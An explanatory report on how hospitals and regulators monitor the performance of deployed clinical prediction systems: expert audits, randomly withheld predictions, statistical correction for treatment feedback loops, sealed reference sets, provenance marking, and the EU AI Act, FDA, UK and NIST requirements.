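The main objection to these audits is that the expert may overlook the same cases as the system. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes this problem with Pap smears. Most American laboratories that re-read negative smears report sensitivities well above 95%, but large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. The re-readers found only 30% of the missed abnormalities when slight ones were included, and none when only more serious ones were counted.

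Suppose 1,000 smears are abnormal and the laboratory catches 800. If re-readers find 30% of the other 200, the laboratory learns of only 60 mistakes and calculates a sensitivity of 93%. It can't correct this figure, because the re-reading doesn't include smears already known to be abnormal, which would show how many the re-readers miss.

Some laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom instead have someone check the smears before the main reading. If this person finds 400 of the 800 abnormal smears that the main reader later catches, her sensitivity is about 50%. If she also finds 100 that the main reader misses, the laboratory can estimate that the main reader missed 200. The estimate will be too low if the missed smears are harder than the others for both readers.

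In the screening example, an expert who found only 30% of the missed cases would need about 25,300 readings instead of 7,600. She would also need further tests to confirm her findings. If she wrongly suspected 1% of healthy scans, 7,600 readings would produce about 76 false findings as well as the real ones.

Another option is to start from patients later diagnosed with cancer. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes an audit of Poland's cervical screening programme that matched smears from 2010–2013 with the national cancer registry to find negative results up to 42 months before a diagnosis. Three pathologists independently re-read each of these smears, with two other slides mixed in per smear so that they wouldn't know which women had cancer. At least two had to agree on the result. An audit like this can show whether the original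 reader overlooked abnormal cells or the smear never contained any, but the hospital has to wait years for the diagnoses.

### Withholding predictions at random

Doctors can find a missed tumour by re-reading a scan, but they can't learn from a treated patient's file what would have happened without treatment. In three of the seven focus groups that Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, engineering teams described this problem with systems they ran. A hospital can get the missing information by hiding predictions for randomly chosen patients, whom staff then treat as they would without the system.

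Suppose the hospital hides its ward alarm for a random tenth of patients but still stores the predictions. The alarm would have flagged 100 of these patients, and about 40 of them deteriorate, which matches the alarm's actual positive predictive value of 40%. If a changed laboratory test had made the alarm less accurate, only about 20 would deteriorate. The hospital can therefore tell a successful treatment from a failing model. However, treatment would have halved the risk for those 100 patients, so about 20 of them deteriorate because the hospital withheld the alarm.

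Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that withholding scores from some people can be more ethical than the alternatives, because a model retrained on distorted outcomes gives everyone inaccurate predictions. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, if a hospital withholds scores from a suitable number of people, the total cost need only rise about fourfold when the population is eight times as large. If the hospital never updates the model, or updates it on the distorted outcomes, the cost grows at least in proportion to the population.

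The paper's example is a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure, so that doctors can prescribe aspirin to women at high risk. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one of its methods would withhold the score from 10,271 women, or 2.6%. The paper gives two slightly different values for the risk without a score, which imply about 16 or 32 extra cases among these women. These figures come from a planning calculation on partly synthetic data, not from a scheme in use.

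Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that withholding predictions isn't an option where nobody can safely go without one, and consider it easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay. It is also easier to justify while nobody knows whether a model helps patients, as is often the case. According to *Clinical deployment environments*, only 358 of the 350,000 studies on a major trial registry in 2020 evaluated machine learning for health, and only 66 of those were randomised. Once a trial shows that a model saves lives, withholding its predictions becomes hard to defend, even though treatment distorts the labels most at that point.

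Another difficulty is that doctors may learn which patients the alarm tends to flag and start treating similar patients whose alarm is hidden. To prevent this, the hospital could randomise whole teams of staff instead of individual patients.

Some hospitals have withheld alerts for a limited time. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, a system identified patients with kidney injury who were taking certain medicines. It prompted doctors to reconsider the prescription for half of these patients and only logged the alert for the rest. For six weeks, the pilot in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* alternated weeks with and without a model that filters shingles vaccination alerts. This design is simpler to organise, but with only three weeks of each, one unusual week could affect the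 result.

Hospitals also run models silently before launch. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports six months of predictions for 1,052 admissions, stored without any clinician seeing them. Because silent predictions can't affect care, the hospital gets clean labels for every patient, but only until it starts using the model.

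*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat) describes how the payment company Stripe routinely chooses not to act on some of its fraud system's decisions. Stripe blocks payments that the system scores as likely fraud. When it trained a second model on a later year's data, the results were much worse, because the first model had removed most of the obvious fraud from the records. Stripe now lets a random share of suspicious payments through and waits to see whether the cardholder disputes them. The share is larger near the threshold, where the system is least certain, and perhaps only one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. Stripe then weights each payment by one over its chance of getting through.

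Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures. Of 1,000,000 payments, the system would block 100,000, but Stripe lets 5,000 of those through and finds that 4,000 are fraudulent. At that rate, 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments had low scores, so the system's sensitivity is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Letting payments through this way allows extra fraud, which a company can limit with a budget, but a hospital can't so easily set a budget for harm to patients.

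In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) try to get more information from a randomised trial, so that fewer patients have to go without treatment. Researchers normally evaluate a model only on the untreated group. Pooling both groups can make the worse of two models look like the better one. Chen and colleagues use the treated patients in two ways and average the results.

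1. They estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment, using the untreated group. A patient with a 40% risk then counts as 0.4 of a patient who would have deteriorated and 0.6 of one who wouldn't.
2. They start from the recorded outcomes and correct for the treatment. If treatment cut a patient's risk by 20 points, they move 0.2 of a patient from the group that stayed well to the group that deteriorated.

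They report that this chose the better model more reliably than using untreated patients alone. But the estimates of risk and treatment effect also come from the trial, and any bias in them can bias the evaluation.

### Statistical correction

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performativity research, notes that withholding predictions is difficult and points to methods that use ordinary records instead. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several such methods. The example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high risk may schedule a follow-up appointment, which can prevent the return.

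A hospital has to decide what to monitor, and this affects what it has to assume.

| What the hospital checks | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with randomised treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average positive and negative predictive values | Every patient had some chance of each treatment, and the records include whatever affected both treatment and outcome | Every patient had some chance of each treatment |
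| The same values within chosen groups of patients | As above | As above |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any group | The records include whatever affected both treatment and outcome | None |

All of the methods keep a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum). Suppose the alarm's positive predictive value should be at least 40%. Each false alarm adds 0.4 to the total and each correct alarm subtracts 0.6, so the total stays near zero while the predictive value is 40%. If the predictive value falls to 30%, the total rises by an average of 0.1 per flagged patient, reaching about 20 after 200 patients. The hospital investigates when the total passes a limit. To correct for treatment, most of the methods also weight each patient by one over the probability of receiving the treatment that patient got.

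The researchers simulated a sudden decline in 12 settings. Ignoring performativity gave erratic results, detecting a decline that affected every patient fastest but ranking among the slowest methods in some other settings. Its speed in the first case was partly because treatment had already lowered the measured values before the decline. Among the methods that allowed for treatment, checking for overly extreme risks was consistently the most likely to detect the decline. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the decline affected the less common treatment, but slowed it when the decline affected the more common one.

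Feng and colleagues therefore think it is reasonable to use ordinary records to check whether predicted risks are too extreme. But the hospital can't verify the assumption about those records. An alarm could also come from a very small group of patients, or from a model that was never well calibrated.

The procedure by Feng and colleagues, which monitors calibration among untreated patients, can also work when nurses use impressions that aren't in the records, provided the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 40% really have that risk, but those whom nurses leave untreated look healthier and have a risk of 30%. If the untreated patients' risk later falls to 20%, the hospital can conclude that the model now overestimates risk by 10 points. This conclusion is wrong if the risk fell only because nurses became better at spotting healthier patients.

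In the simulations, the test usually took longer to detect a decline when doctors trusted the model more, because fewer high-risk patients went untreated. When trust was high, an alternative method that weighted patients by their probability of treatment never detected the decline, even though it used the exact probabilities.

They also tried their test on past records from 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so the cause was unclear. When the researchers retrained the model continually, the test raised no alarm, and the model's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still close to guessing. A hospital that monitors only calibration could therefore keep a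 model that is hardly any use.

### Sealed reference cases

A sealed reference set is a collection of cases with carefully checked diagnoses that the system's developers never see. The hospital runs the system on them every month. If nobody has changed the software or the way the hospital prepares the images, a deterministic system should produce identical results each time. If the set included 200 diseased scans, an update that cut sensitivity from 90% to 80% would reduce detections from 180 to about 160, and the hospital could see which cases had changed. Most of the work comes at the start, when experts have to agree on the diagnoses.

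If sensitivity fell because the patients had changed, however, the system would still detect 180. To detect this kind of change, a hospital could keep an old version of its system, as the European weather centre does, and run it on newly labelled cases. If the old and current versions both do worse than before, the cases have probably become harder.

Reference sets go out of date because new scanners produce different images and new guidelines can make an old diagnosis wrong. The hospital could replace a fifth of the cases each year, so that most of the set stays comparable from one year to the next.

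Results can also be misleading when developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 100 diseased scans, every version has a true sensitivity of 85%, and their errors are unrelated. The highest score will be about 92% on average, by luck alone. Similar versions share many errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. The repeated tests of the Moscow mammography system were vulnerable to this.

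Keeping a test set sealed is especially hard when the system runs on the supplier's computers, since every test sends the supplier the cases. If the supplier later trains on them, the system may remember them, as GPT-4 seems to have done with old programming problems. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics textbook, includes an exercise on detecting when a benchmark partly measures how well systems have adapted to it. One way is to collect new cases in the same way as the old ones and test the system on both. If it does much better on the old cases, they are no longer a fair test.

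### Human-made data and records of origin

A reserve of human-made data is an archive that nobody overwrites, such as a hospital's reports from before it used AI. It gives developers clean data for retraining and a fixed baseline, which serves the same purpose as the original text used to detect the shared drift of the eight language models. Storage is cheap, but privacy rules may limit how long a hospital can keep records. The archive also goes out of date, so somebody has to keep adding new human-made cases.

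Each new record needs a note of who or what produced it. For a diagnosis, the note should include whether the doctor had seen the system's answer and whether anyone had acted on that answer. Without this information, developers can't tell an independent label from a doctor's agreement with the system.

These marks are easy to lose. A doctor may copy a paragraph into another note without its mark, or a hospital may export its records in a format that has no field for the mark. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, survives copying but weakens when someone rewrites the text.

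Suppose AI writes 40% of a hospital's notes and marks all of them, and 95% of the marks survive each transfer between computer systems. After five transfers, 23% of the AI notes have lost their marks, and 13% of the notes that appear to be human came from AI. It would be safer to mark the human notes and treat every unmarked note as doubtful. The hospital would then lose the use of 23% of its human notes, but the rest would be reliably human, provided the marks were accurate to begin with. They wouldn't be if doctors signed AI drafts as their own work.

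### Keeping experts in practice

Paying experts to keep practising a task that AI has taken over still seems to be a proposal, like the tax-funded corps of radiologists that Froomkin and colleagues considered. In the nearest existing scheme, Americans who read Pap smears take a 10-slide test every year and need 90% to pass. Anyone who fails twice receives training and has colleagues re-examine their slides until scoring at least 90% on a 20-slide test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* lets the organisations that run these tests borrow slides from laboratories.

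A set of 10 slides gives only a rough measure. If every slide counted equally, someone who was right on 80% of slides would pass about 38% of the time with 10 slides and 21% of the time with 20. People may also be more careful in a test than in their daily work, and a yearly test gives them almost no practice.

A hospital could use its random audit to give the expert practice, since she has to read the scans unaided. The 7,600 cleared scans alone would be poor practice because only 8 to 16 show disease. If the hospital mixed in 200 scans with known disease, she would see more abnormal cases, and the hospital could measure her sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points. This would add little more than three hours of reading. But someone has already found the disease in those 200 scans, so they are probably easier than the ones the system misses.

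### Matching designs to failures

| Design | Failure it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of cleared cases | The system misses more disease | Cases the expert also overlooks |
| Audit concentrated near the threshold | The same, with about half the readings | New mistakes the system makes confidently |
| Audit of earlier results from people later diagnosed | Past mistakes by the reader or the system | Recent mistakes, and disease nobody has diagnosed |
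| Randomised withholding | Worse predictions, even when staff act on them | Small declines, if few people go without predictions |
| Statistical correction | Loss of calibration or predictive value | Declines hidden by unrecorded changes in who gets treatment |
| Sealed reference cases | Harmful changes to the software | Changes in the patients |
| Old version run on new labelled cases | Changes in the patients | Faults only in the new version |
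| Reserve of human-made data | Models that have drifted together | Errors on diseases newer than the reserve |
| Provenance marks | AI output used as an independent label | Output with a lost or false mark |
| Regular tests of experts | Loss of skill | Careless work outside the test |

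## What do regulators require, and how much monitoring is done?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to monitor them for as long as they are in use. It leaves most of the method to the companies, and its monitoring article does not mention independent labels.

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first group is systems for uses listed in the Act, including some in the administration of justice. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system that reads chest X-rays would normally be in the second group.

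### The rule on feedback loops

If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, Article 15(4) of the Act requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence its later input. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*).

A predictive policing system that updates itself every night would be a clear case, if it counted as high-risk. The ward alarm is harder to classify because its developers, who retrain it once a year, could argue that each version is a new system that has stopped learning. The word "biased" is also hard to apply to the ward alarm, since its first predictions were right and its data became misleading because treatment worked. The word does fit the simulated model whose wrong predictions of death came true.

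### Does the Act reach a locked system?

A locked system doesn't change after release. Suppose a company trains one on a hospital's X-ray reports, 40% of which another company's AI drafted, and sells it for ten years. The system may have learned the other AI's mistakes, but the rule on feedback loops doesn't seem to cover it because it has stopped learning.

Article 15(4) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act also requires every high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. A blind spot copied from another system could count as such an error, but this requirement doesn't mention training data. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, but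 also find shortcomings in those rules.

Article 10's rules on data management cover "the origin of data", according to RGPD's *Article 10*, an unofficial copy of the text. The company would therefore need some procedure for finding out where its X-ray reports came from. It is less clear whether it would have to identify which sentences an AI drafted, and it couldn't do so if the hospital kept no record.

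The European Commission's *Article 72*, on monitoring after sale, applies whether or not a system is still learning. It requires the company to systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including a consistent, appropriate level of accuracy. The Act's rules on data and performance therefore cover the locked system, but its rule on feedback loops probably does not.

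"Where relevant", monitoring must also include an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. This requirement fits the hospital that runs a kidney model and a death model at once, but it fits less naturally when one system has learned from another's old reports. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, which explains the purpose of Article 72, refers to interaction with "other devices and software", which suggests systems in use together.

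Article 72 has two gaps that affect labels. First, the data "may be provided by deployers", the organisations that use the system, or come from other sources. The article doesn't require a hospital to have experts re-read cleared scans, though deployers have duties elsewhere in the Act. Second, the duty excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces. A police force might well consider records of where officers went to be sensitive, and those records are needed to correct a predictive policing system for its own influence.

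### When the rules apply

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 15, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
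| 2 December 2027 | Articles 10 and 15 apply to systems for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 10 and 15 apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The guidance will include an optional template for monitoring plans. The original Act would have let the Commission impose one. Companies can now fit their plans to their own products, but regulators may find it harder to compare results between companies.

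The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the article as applying from 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. The article probably has little effect yet, because the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. The Act also exempts systems that go on sale before the main requirements apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

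This exemption could last for decades. If a company sells the first copy of an X-ray system in July 2028, it can sell more copies of the same model in 2035 without meeting the new requirements. A locked system in a changing hospital can get worse without any change to its design, so the exemption covers many of the systems that most need monitoring. The exemption may also discourage repairs, because a company that retrains a system to deal with drift might have to meet all the requirements at once. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change, which would trigger them.

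Medical devices are less exposed to this problem because their manufacturers already have monitoring duties under EU medical device law. Article 72 lets manufacturers combine the two sets of duties. However, the Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit requirements because a product's own law gives equal protection. Those requirements may include Article 15. If the Commission decides that medical device law already covers feedback loops, Article 15(4) may add little for hospitals.

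### Medical devices in the United States and the United Kingdom

American law deals with retraining more directly. A manufacturer applying to the FDA can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again.

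This helps with drift, because the company can retrain sooner. But the tests in the plan are only as reliable as their labels. The ward alarm's faulty second version, for example, would pass a test on the previous year's cases.

The plan also covers only updates, so it doesn't show whether an unchanged system is getting worse. In September 2025 the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, but the request doesn't oblige manufacturers to do anything.

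In Great Britain, rules that took effect in June 2025 require medical device manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The rules apply to devices with and without AI, and are separate from the rule that a person must sign off every X-ray report.

Incident reports are a poor way to detect gradual decline because somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to the system. When the screening system got worse, each extra missed patient would have looked like an ordinary missed case. Reports also leave out how often people used the system. Ten reports could mean a serious problem if a system has read 1,000 scans, or a very small one if it has read a million.

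### What practitioners told NIST

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes three online workshops held in April and May 2025 for federal officials (33 people), invited outside experts (26) and a NIST consortium (157). These figures add up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from 87 papers by theme.

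They grouped monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply them to the ward alarm.

| Category | What people monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The risk of flagged patients under usual care |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Alerts that arrive late because a server failed |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether nurses act on the alerts |
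| Security | Attacks and misuse | Tampering with the records the alarm uses |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether the monitoring plan is up to date |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether fewer patients die across all hospitals |

Participants complained that they lacked good ground truth datasets, and Rao and colleagues cite research that describes labels after deployment as often late, expensive or unavailable. Some participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline before deployment. Without one, a hospital can't tell whether an audit result shows a decline.

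One participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Another asked how to monitor drift when people act more quickly on what monitoring finds. The second question is close to the ward alarm's problem, but the report does not answer it.

The report also lists "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" as a gap. A feedback loop here means that people and a system influence each other, such as when users change their behaviour or developers use customers' comments to improve a model. The list doesn't include systems that learn from one another's outputs.

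The report creates no duties. It mainly covers generative AI, such as chatbots, though its authors think the ideas apply more widely. The participants weren't a representative sample, so their comments show which problems practitioners face but not how common those problems are. Rao and colleagues count the comments and papers in each category, but these counts also can't show how many organisations monitor their systems.

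The random audit of eye screening in India shows that a developer can keep auditing for years, but it covers only one system. The reviews of PATTERN show that a legal duty can produce unusually detailed results, though not always on time. Some hospitals may do careful checks that they never publish, so other users of the same system can't learn from them.

### Who pays, who has the data and who bears the loss

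At an assumed €100 an hour, the 127-hour audit of cleared scans would cost the screening department about €12,700, or 13 cents for each scan it handles in a year. That seems a low price for finding out whether the system has begun to miss twice as many cases. But every hospital with the same system can benefit from one hospital's audit, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it.

The supplier could pay for monitoring and spread the cost over all its customers, but one NIST participant pointed out that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them. Customers may not, because a system with monitoring looks the same on delivery as one without it.

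The information needed for monitoring is also divided between the hospital, which has the patients' later diagnoses, and the supplier, which knows how the model works and when it changed. Rao and colleagues report that privacy law and promises to customers can prevent companies from sharing activity logs. Companies also keep details of their models secret to protect their business or avoid legal trouble.

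If an audit finds that a system's performance has declined, the hospital may have to recall patients and the supplier may lose sales. An undetected decline mainly harms the patients whose disease the system missed, and most of them never learn why. Participants mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents, and some doubted whether a company can be trusted to monitor its own compliance. A supplier that publishes an honest audit may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Requiring every supplier to publish audits would remove that disadvantage.

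But an organization can meet a duty to monitor while measuring the wrong things. Participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easiest to get. For a hospital, the easiest data are alarm counts and drift tests, which don't need an expert. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. If regulators required a steady or rising AUROC, for example, the harmful radiotherapy model would pass.

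### The case against heavier duties

Regulation can delay useful tools. In the large randomised trial of heart-trace warnings, the death rate was 0.7 percentage points lower in the warning group. If a group of hospitals with 10,000 similar patients a year got the same benefit, a six-month delay would lead to about 35 more deaths. The EU gave a related reason for the Omnibus, saying that complying with the Act had been a heavier burden than expected.

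This is a strong argument against long approval procedures but a weaker one against audits after launch, since a hospital can start using a system while experts check a sample of its work. But audits do take up experts' time. Radiologists are scarce in the United Kingdom, and 127 hours spent re-reading cleared scans could instead be spent on X-rays that nobody has read. In a hospital with a long backlog, that might well find more disease.

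Detailed rules can also go out of date. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Monitoring methods also depend on the task, so a rule designed for cancer screening would make little sense for a ward alarm, where treatment changes the outcomes. Administrative rules can slow monitoring, and one participant described waiting months for permission to run studies exempt from the usual rules on human-subjects research.

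Small hospitals have the best case for an exemption. A clinic with 10,000 scans a year would need nearly as many expert readings as the large department, so the audit would cost it about €1.27 per scan instead of 13 cents. Qualified people to oversee monitoring are also hard to find, according to participants.

Ten such clinics could share one audit and bring the cost back to 13 cents. A shared audit works if the system gets worse at all ten, for instance after a faulty software update. But if misses double at only one clinic, perhaps because it bought a new scanner, the combined miss rate rises by a tenth. The expert would find, on average, about nine missed cases instead of eight, and the audit would usually fail to detect the problem.
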